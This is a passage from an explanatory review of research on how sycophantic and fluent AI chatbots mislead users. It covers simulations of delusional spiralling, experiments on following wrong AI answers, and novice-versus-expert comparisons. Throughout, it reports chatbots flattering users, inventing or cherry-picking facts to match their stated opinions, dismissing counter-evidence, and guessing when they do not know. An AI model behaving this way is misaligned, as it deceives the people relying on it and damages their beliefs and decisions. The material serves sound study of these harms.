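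More people dropped out of some groups than others, which could distort these comparisons. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw sets that fitted their guess. Perhaps the most confused participants left. The main result would still hold in that case. If those 16.1% were left out of the discovery rate and none of them had found the rule, the group's rate would be about 25% rather than 29.5%, still four times the default rate. If their confidence had not changed at all, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

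The evidence for several of the finer comparisons is weaker. As the researchers predicted, sets that fitted the guess led to fewer discoveries than sets that broke it (8.4% against 14.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Default GPT-5.1 led to significantly fewer discoveries than sets that broke the guess, but only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), and the 95% confidence interval just included zero.

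Default GPT-5.1 also did not differ significantly from the chatbot instructed to confirm, in either discovery (p = 0.686) or confidence (p = 0.159). Batista and Griffiths called the two equivalent based on additional tests. But those tests allowed a difference of up to 11.9 points in discovery, twice the default group's discovery rate, and up to 11.3 points in confidence, twice that group's gain. They rule out a large difference but do not show that the two chatbots behave alike.

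The group that received enthusiastic praise found the rule twice as often as the default group, although the researchers report no test of that difference. So there is no sign here that warm language did more harm than the choice of examples. Surprisingly, random sets worked better than sets picked to disprove the guess. A set such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "rising by two" but not "rising by equal steps", whereas random sets probably ruled out several wrong ideas at once.

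The task took about five minutes and nothing depended on it. A manager has more reason to be careful with her company's data, but she also starts with stronger opinions. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether these differences would strengthen or weaken the effect.

### A simulated conversation of 100 rounds

Three rounds are too few to show where a long conversation leads. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 rounds. The paper concerns people who become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, for example, worked as an accountant and had no earlier record of psychiatric problems, but his conversations convinced him that the universe around him was false and that he was trapped in it. In the simulation, the user wants to know which of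 two claims is true and starts by giving each a 50% chance. Every round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure of one claim, she has a 70% chance of stating that one.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

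In the third step, the chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent a fact, with probability π, the sycophancy rate. Otherwise it reports one of its two facts at random. It is not set up to promote either claim. In the basic version, the user assumes every report is an honest, random pick. Each report therefore shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 toward one claim or the other, and she becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it.

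Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user reached that 99%. She almost never did with an impartial chatbot, but she did in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered, because its reports carried no information about the truth and built on whichever opinion she happened to voice first. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

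They also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled the user less often than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. False statements do some harm on their own, but they do more when they match what the user already thinks, because each one makes the user more likely to repeat the opinion that prompted it.

The value of π for a real chatbot is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50–70% as a rough guide, based on tests published in 2025. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found widely varying rates in newer models. Neither set of tests measured exactly what π stands for.

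### Misleading with true statements

Banning invented facts does not solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that could report only true facts but still chose the one that best suited the user. It misled her less often than the chatbot that made things up, but the rate rose with π and was significantly above that of an impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1.

Suppose that, in the model, the chatbot always flatters and the user states the false claim. The chatbot has two facts to choose from, and the chance that at least one supports her claim is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. An impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact only 40% of the time. If she states the true claim instead, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 84%.

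While she is undecided, these two cases balance out, and 60% of the reports she hears still favour the truth. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, she states it so often that most reports support it, although each report is true. If she starts undecided, hearing three more misleading reports than accurate ones is enough to take her past that point. After that, the chatbot's choices tend to make her surer of the false claim.

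The manager could have the same problem with a chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources. If she says that one weekend is enough, it can cite real companies that finished in a weekend and leave out those that did not. She could check every citation without finding a mistake.

### Knowing about the bias

Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot works, except for the value of π. She starts by treating every value as equally likely, and estimates π alongside the question itself as the conversation goes on. Her estimates are right on average, and she is misled far less often. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the chart for informed users runs only to 0.015, while the one for naive users runs to 0.6. An informed user's risk of reaching 99% confidence in the false claim is therefore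 at most about 1.5% in this model.

The risk remains because she has only the conversation to learn from. When a chatbot keeps agreeing with her, it may be flattering her, or she may be right. At moderate rates of sycophancy, many of its reports are honest, so she is right to give them some weight, but in an unlucky run this leads her to believe the false claim. Her risk was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates (π) from 0.1 to 0.5. From 0.6 upwards it declined, as the flattery became easy to detect. But a user who detects heavy flattery learns only to ignore the chatbot. She avoids a false belief but ends about where she began, at 50% confidence, still unable to tell which claim is true.

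A sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts misled informed users more often than one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selecting among true facts leaves fewer statistical traces. Real cases also suggest that suspicion is not enough to protect users. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, kept spiralling after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

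Chandra and colleagues compare their result with an older one from economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who must report the outcome of an investigation honestly but may choose what kind of investigation to run. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows all this, correctly puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of the 60, and convicts them all.

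Her beliefs are perfectly calibrated. On average they match the 30% she started with, as they must for anyone who follows Bayes' rule and knows how the evidence came about. But she makes the right decision in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody. Only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence, by gaining 60 convictions.

Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example of praise acted like the prosecutor, praising every sound plan and only a quarter of the unsound ones. It would then praise 40 plans in 100, and half of those would be sound. A manager who knew these rates and was willing to go ahead at even odds would approve all 40. A chatbot that praised 85% of unsound plans would influence her much less, because she would know to ignore its praise. Similarly, informed users in the simulation were safer with a heavy flatterer than with a moderate one. The comparison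 is not exact, because the prosecutor always wants a conviction, while the simulated chatbot supports whatever the user has just said.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner can be misled, nobody should be surprised when ordinary people are. This applies only to people in the same situation as the simulated user, who reasons perfectly but can learn only through the chatbot. The manager can also ask a colleague or try something out.

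Outside evidence helps a great deal, but it may first have to offset a lot of unearned confidence. Suppose she tries the plan on a copy of the database, and that such trials succeed for 90% of sound plans and 10% of unsound ones (again, invented numbers). A failed trial divides the odds that the plan is sound by nine. If she had correctly put the chance at 22%, it falls to 3%. If she had overrated the chatbot's praise and put it at 54%, it falls to 12%, still low enough to stop her. But if she had asked the chatbot three times and become 96% sure, the same failure leaves her 75% sure.

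Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They track the user's belief as H, the logarithm of her odds in favour of a false idea. In the simplest case it changes at the rate

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H,

where r is her tendency to return to an undecided state and a is the strength of the feedback, which combines the chatbot's echoing with her taste for flattery. When a is below 2r, she drifts back to indecision. Above 2r, indecision becomes unstable and she settles into a firm belief on one side or the other. Genuine evidence against the idea subtracts a constant from the right-hand side, and if it is strong enough it can reverse a settled belief. Evidence that the chatbot selects to suit her grows with H instead, so it acts like a larger a and holds her more tightly. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit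 the model to data from people, so it shows what could happen rather than how often it does.

Users may not look for outside evidence where they most need it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models users who check an answer more often when it surprises them. In that model, the best way for a chatbot to look reliable is to shade its answers towards what the user expects, even though it isn't rewarded for agreeing. Users are then least likely to check the answers that agree with them. Outside evidence may not help even when it does enter a conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence, although its logs were collected to study delusional spirals and are not typical conversations.

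### Whether people allow for selection

Batista and Griffiths's analysis and the basic version of the simulation both assume that users take a chatbot's examples as a fair sample. Experiments without AI suggest that many people do make this mistake. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) studied how people form beliefs when they see only part of the available information. Some participants corrected fully for what was missing, but many others stated exactly the beliefs expected of someone who ignored it. Enke was interested in news sources that pass on a story when it matches what their audience already believes, which is close to what a sycophantic chatbot does. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found that participants in an investment game strongly neglected selection when learning from other people's results.

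These findings make the assumption plausible for only some users, and people may be warier of a chatbot with a reputation for flattery than of a newspaper. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents a rival model in which users discount the flattery they expect, so flattery distorts their choices only when it exceeds what they are used to. Telling people about the bias may not produce that discount. In an experiment on interpersonal advice, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what users thought of a sycophantic chatbot but did not make them less susceptible to it.

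## How fluent answers are taken for correct ones

A manager who cannot check a chatbot's answer about databases can still see how long it is and how sure it sounds. These features would help her judge the answer only if correct answers were longer and surer than wrong ones. Smooth delivery is weak evidence even in human experts, as Goldman noted, and a language model writes smoothly about almost anything, even when its facts are wrong.

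Fluency may also stop her from checking at all. People tend to check their work when it feels difficult, and *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links instant, fluent AI answers to a loss of that feeling, especially among novices.

### Length and tone

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a right answer from a wrong one by reading the explanation that comes with it. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and world history, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

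A language model assigns a probability to the answer it picks, but ordinary users never see this probability. Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with participants' estimates of how likely the answers were to be right. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, so they did not get most of the information about which answers were doubtful.

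Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%, which is worse than a regular user would expect. But the choice of questions does not explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own probabilities separated the two quite well on the same questions.

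In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether an answer began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and whether it came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants trusted answers more when they sounded surer. They also trusted answers with long explanations most and those with no explanation least. Yet their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference. The long explanations, of around a hundred words, made people more confident in right and wrong answers alike. Both scores are low partly because the researchers varied the tone without regard to how likely the model was to be right, so participants could not use it to judge accuracy.

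When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates for which the tone matched the model's hidden probability, both calibration and discrimination improved. The participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, because learning that an answer is doubtful does not provide a better one. A manager in that position could still take the doubtful points to someone who knows databases.

### Following wrong answers

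*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied what people do with an AI's answer to a problem they could solve themselves. Its three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

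In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and correct | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of the AI's correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their acceptance was therefore weak evidence that an answer was correct, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.16 (0.927 / 0.798). Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, an accepted answer was about 54% likely to be right. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the wrong answers.

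Access to the AI raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Accuracy in the AI group averaged about 51%, so confidence exceeded accuracy by 26 points. People without AI were also overconfident, by about 20 points.

In their third experiment, which had 450 participants, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither the payments nor the feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the correct advice (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. They were about 1.6 times as likely to accept correct advice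 as wrong advice, compared with about 1.1 times for the other group.

Participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice. Their accuracy was 45.5% when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle without AI. This time they rated their confidence after each puzzle, and they were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Their ratings did carry some information, since ten extra points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being correct. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and managers seldom get feedback so quickly.

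### Fewer admissions of ignorance

A person who does not know something can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether AI advice changes that choice. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that people seldom write about online so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

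In the second experiment, a replication of the first, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 3%. The effect was about as large in a later experiment that displayed the AI's answer automatically, as a search engine might. Across the conditions without payment, 27.5% of responses were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. Replacing admissions of ignorance with wrong answers would not have reduced the number of correct answers, so some people must have given up a correct answer that they knew or could have reached.

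Using AI made people's calibration much worse. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who worked without AI or payment rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, and 28% of their responses were correct. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and 10% of responses were correct.

Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people 10 cents for a correct answer, fined them 10 cents for a wrong one, and did neither if they declined. In the version that reminded people of these terms at every question, the share of declined questions rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. The payments also made people consult the AI less often and raised accuracy among those who had it from 11% to 16%. Those with AI still answered far too often. At these rates, they would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without AI.

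### Confidence that passes from the AI to the user

People who work with a confident AI may become surer of their own ability as well as of the AI's answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI and then 40 more alone. When working with the AI, they stated their own prediction and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's, so any influence had to come from earlier cases.

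Unlike the chatbots in the previous two studies, this AI was reliable. It was right in 32 of 40 cases, and its displayed confidence averaged 80.4%. The participants were right about 64% of the time without its help. While they worked with the AI, their confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's confidence level. It stayed closer to that level after the AI was removed, although their accuracy did not change.

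For most people this made calibration worse. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% took them further from their own accuracy. Another 25 were more confident than the AI, and copying its confidence would have brought them closer to their own accuracy. Before the AI stage, the more accurate participants had been slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). During and after it, there was no detectable relation between accuracy and confidence.

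Confidence borrowed from an AI can also lead people to rely too little on its advice. Among people who received the AI's prediction as advice and then made a final choice, those with worse calibration more often kept their own wrong prediction when the AI's was right. Li and colleagues suggest that people who had become too sure of themselves saw less need for the advice.

Immediate feedback weakened the effect. Participants who learned after each prediction whether it was correct ended with confidence not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. No group worked without AI throughout, so practice may account for some of the change in confidence, though practice alone would not obviously explain why some people who began more confident than the AI became less so. The AI displayed its confidence as a number, and Li and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot's confident prose has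 the same effect.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people rate work they have just done with AI. In their first study, 246 participants used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Participants scored three points higher than a norm population but overestimated their scores by four points. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings. The norm population was not a control group, so the three-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much the AI helped.

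Participants with higher AI literacy, especially technical knowledge, were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, and people who know AI well may differ from others in many ways. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that such literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Someone can understand how a language model produces text and still be unable to tell whether its solution to a logic problem is valid.

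People who use AI do not always overestimate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people in five conditions, four of which involved AI, and asked them to predict their scores on a final test. All five groups underestimated their scores on average, by 0.93 points without AI and by 0.53 with ordinary AI assistance. The differences between conditions were not significant, and neither were the differences in how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Predicting a test score differs from rating work done with AI, and people may be more modest when they look ahead.

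### When deferring to an AI is rational

Shaw and Nave made their chatbot wrong half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model would get wrong, so neither result shows how often an ordinary chatbot misleads people. Three stronger models often answered the film questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people's admissions of ignorance fall as much when the AI is usually right.

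If an AI is usually right, following it may be the best choice. Shaw and Nave write that deference is "not inherently irrational", since an AI may be statistically better than the person consulting it. When participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues rejected a model's multiple-choice answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They would have done better to accept the model's answers, even though most of them were wrong. Deference can also save time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle solved 32.6% without AI, while frequent users of the chatbot solved 71.3% when it was correct.

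The value of scrutiny depends on how often the AI is wrong. The table applies the acceptance rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment to 100 consultations with an AI that is wrong 50% of the time and 100 with one that is wrong 5% of the time. It assumes people would accept answers at the same rates in both cases.

| What happens to the AI's answers | AI wrong 50% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time |
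|---|---|---|
| User accepts a correct answer | 46 | 88 |
| User accepts a wrong answer | 40 | 4 |
| User rejects a correct answer | 4 | 7 |
| User rejects a wrong answer | 10 | 1 |

Someone who accepted every answer would get 50 of the 100 puzzles right with the first AI and 95 with the second. With the first AI, the participants' scrutiny would raise the number of correct answers from 50 to at most 56, if they solved every puzzle on which they rejected a wrong answer. With the second, the same scrutiny would lower it from 95 to at most 89, because seven of the eight answers they rejected would have been correct. So people who discriminate this poorly would get more puzzles right by accepting all of a reliable AI's answers than by trying to catch its mistakes.

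Having the AI available raised accuracy on average even in Shaw and Nave's experiment. If an AI is wrong with probability e, and people use it as they did there, their expected accuracy is

71.0% × (1 − e) + 31.5% × e.

That gives 51% accuracy when the AI is wrong half the time and 69% when it is wrong 5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. The AI would have to be wrong more than about 64% of the time before people using it did worse than people working alone. If confidence stayed at 77%, people using the more reliable AI would be overconfident by only 8 points, less than people without AI.

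These sums treat every mistake as equally costly, which a manager cannot do. Suppose a correct instruction from the chatbot saves her $1,000 of work and a wrong one destroys records worth $30,000 (invented figures). At a 5% error rate, following each instruction unchecked gains an average of 0.95 × $1,000 and loses an average of 0.05 × $30,000, a net loss of $550. At 50%, the net loss is $14,500. Following instructions unchecked pays only if a mistake costs less than (1 − e) / e times what a success is worth, where e is the error rate. That multiple is 19 at a 5% error rate and 1 at 50%. Testing each instruction on a copy of the database first would avoid an average loss of $1,500 per instruction even at the 5% error rate, if the test caught every mistake.

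The case for deference also depends on the user having some idea of the AI's error rate. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had little information for judging it, and their confidence hardly changed with the number of wrong answers they received. They would probably have trusted a good chatbot and a bad one about equally. In Li and colleagues' study, even an accurate and well-calibrated AI left most people with a less accurate view of their own ability.

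### How often current models guess

People could defer to an AI much more safely if it declined to answer when it did not know. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this for the firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Models gain points for correct answers and lose points for wrong ones, but are not penalised for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis reported that, at the test's launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

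The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". To calculate it, the firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and finds the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or a refusal. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. It later reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both also at maximum effort. Google's models guess far less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon at 4% on high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort, though Carbon's rate on high effort was 11% in October. In October, the firm removed questions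 that had become too easy, so the September figures are not strictly comparable with those from the revised test.

A model can have high accuracy and still guess often when it cannot answer a question. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% without a full answer. It therefore guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer. If it guessed at Argon's rate of 4%, it would answer fewer than 1% of the questions wrongly, and a user who accepted all its answers would make far fewer mistakes without knowing any more about the subject.

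About 13% of the answers Claude Fable 5.2 gave were wrong, which is between the 5% and 50% in the earlier calculation. The test uses hard factual questions, so error rates on everyday ones are probably lower. A manager may reasonably rely on such a model to tell her what a database command does if a mistake would be easy to undo. But a low error rate on facts gives her little reason to accept the model's praise of her plan. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that a model that seldom overpraises chemistry answers may often overpraise moral reasoning. Its responses are equally fluent in both cases.

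## What prior knowledge changes: novices and specialists compared

A database engineer might notice that the manager's plan has no backup step, even if a chatbot had just called the plan excellent. AI feedback is therefore likely to mislead non-specialists more than specialists. An experiment that tests only novices can't show this, because specialists might have made the same mistakes. A better test gives the same AI output to people with different levels of skill. Studies of this kind suggest that expertise partly protects people from being misled.

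### Novices and a chatbot that agrees with them

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to repair two faulty programs. One trained a model to predict who had a high income, and the other a model to pick out high-quality wines.

The researchers had planted four errors in each program. In the income program, the data contained ten times as many people in one income group as in the other, the model could grow so complex that it memorised its training data, and the code failed to shuffle the data and mishandled categories. In the wine program, one measurement was about a million times larger than another, a few wines had extreme values, there were slightly unequal numbers of good and bad wines, and a badly chosen setting kept the model too simple.

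Students used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran GPT-4.1. A separate model inferred the student's misconceptions from each question and passed them to the chatbot. One chatbot had instructions to affirm whatever the student believed and never to correct or hint. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected the misconceptions. If a student thought the income model was too simple when it was too complex, and asked how to fix it, the first chatbot would help make it more complex.

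Before each chat, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. They also rated 12 statements about it from −100 (sure it is false) to 100 (sure it is true). They then worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes and rated the statements again.

With the corrective chatbot, students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement, where 100% means matching the fully repaired program. With the agreeable one, they achieved 4.8%, which was not significantly different from zero. They asked both chatbots similar numbers of misguided questions and followed their advice about equally often. But they spent 47.4% of their time with the agreeable chatbot making wrong changes on its advice (overreliance), compared with 3% with the corrective one.

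In the quizzes, correction had a narrower effect, mainly changing how sure students were of their answers. Their confidence moved towards the right answers after they used the corrective chatbot, especially on statements they had got wrong, but did not change significantly after they used the agreeable one. The number of statements they got right did not differ significantly between the two chatbots.

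Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five mentioned only differences such as tone, formatting or depth of explanation. Students rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they felt that the corrective one offered more alternatives and that their program improved more with it. Some blamed their own questions for the poor answers. Three said that they treat an upbeat tone as a warning sign, but this would not have helped them here, because in a separate test on misguided questions the agreeable chatbot's answers were less positive in tone than the corrective one's.

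The gap between two ordinary chatbots would probably be smaller. Bo and colleagues built one chatbot to be sycophantic, and the list of misconceptions made the other more corrective than usual. They also encouraged students to state their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with. The sample was small, and results with the sycophantic chatbot varied widely, with a standard deviation of 63 percentage points.

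Since every participant was a novice, the experiment can't show whether specialists would have done better. Scores on a five-question knowledge test didn't predict how much students' beliefs improved, and a separate analysis found that they didn't predict who noticed the sycophancy either. But the students were so alike that these results are weak evidence about the effect of prior knowledge. Experience with chatbots seemed to matter more, since the agreeable chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of frequent AI users. But these users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, so it is unclear what protected them.

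### Choosing among suggestions

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) compared stronger and weaker performers directly. Their 640 participants owned small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food stalls and poultry farms. About half, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the rest received business guides.

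*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the later version in *Management Science*, reports no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But the assistant made owners who had been performing poorly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been performing well may have gained over 15%.

Owners of strong and weak businesses asked for much the same things. Otis and colleagues trained a program to guess from an owner's messages which kind of business they ran, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The two groups also received similar advice. The proposed reason for the difference is that owners, who received about 24 suggestions on average, chose different ones to act on.

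Weak performers tended to choose generic advice. About 51% of weak performers with the assistant mentioned advertising or cutting prices when they described recent changes, compared with 39% of those without it. Discounts and advertisements cost money and pay off only if they bring in enough extra sales. Strong performers were more likely to describe changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

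Earlier experiments had found the opposite, that AI helped the weakest workers most. Otis and colleagues point out that those experiments set narrow tasks, such as writing a press release or answering customers, where the AI's help was either mostly good or mostly bad. A business owner has to decide which suggestions to use. The manager would face the same difficulty if a chatbot gave her ten ways to speed up the migration and two of them risked losing records.

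This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote, so it is less certain than the difference in results. Weak performance is also an imperfect sign of poor judgement, because an owner with a bad location or little cash might gain less from the same advertisement. The experiment did not measure sycophancy, so it shows that advice can harm people who choose badly from it, whether or not the advice flatters them.

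### Experience in medicine

In medicine, researchers have given the same AI advice to people with different amounts of training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

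| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

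Less experienced people can trust AI advice too little as well as too much. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and physicians on ear infections, with simulated AI advice that was right 86% of the time. The students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely to follow wrong advice and the most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Their main difficulty was therefore distinguishing right advice from wrong, and telling them to trust the AI less would probably have reduced the first kind of mistake but increased the second.

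AI feedback also helped students in fewer cases than qualified radiographers in a study of X-rays. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers the output of a weak AI model, which was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy in both groups except when the model was wrong. It also did not help students on images that showed a fracture or other abnormality.

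All these participants had at least begun professional training. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared how ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' medical answers. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. For Gemini, laypeople had more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. Either pattern could be due to chance with so few raters, but laypeople would need to know which one applied before using clarity or trust to judge an answer's accuracy.

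Differences among doctors may be smaller. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), specialists gave AI diagnostic reasoning slightly lower scores than non-specialists did, but the differences were not significant.

### How specialists are misled

Specialists can often check the evidence behind an answer, but this can mislead them as well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but gave up 23 right ones.

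The physicians also judged whether the citations supported the AI's answer. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, at least two of them found support for about 85% of the AI's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so apparent support was a good reason to trust an answer somewhat more.

When the AI was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if a citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the more misleading citations may have come with harder questions. No laypeople took part, so we can't tell from this study how much medical training helped.

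Professional training may help little with problems it doesn't cover. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) adapted a task that an earlier study had given to anonymous internet users. Physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. They decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was false. In both sensitivity groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, so the drug's effectiveness was 50 on a scale of 100.

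The 105 physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its effectiveness was zero. These physicians still rated it at 68 for the highly sensitive patients and 47 for the others.

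Their own choices partly explain why they did not learn. Like Wason's students, they mostly tested cases where they expected success. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. Their ratings for this group, 70 and 68, are close to the share of treated patients who recovered, as if they had not compared treated patients with untreated ones.

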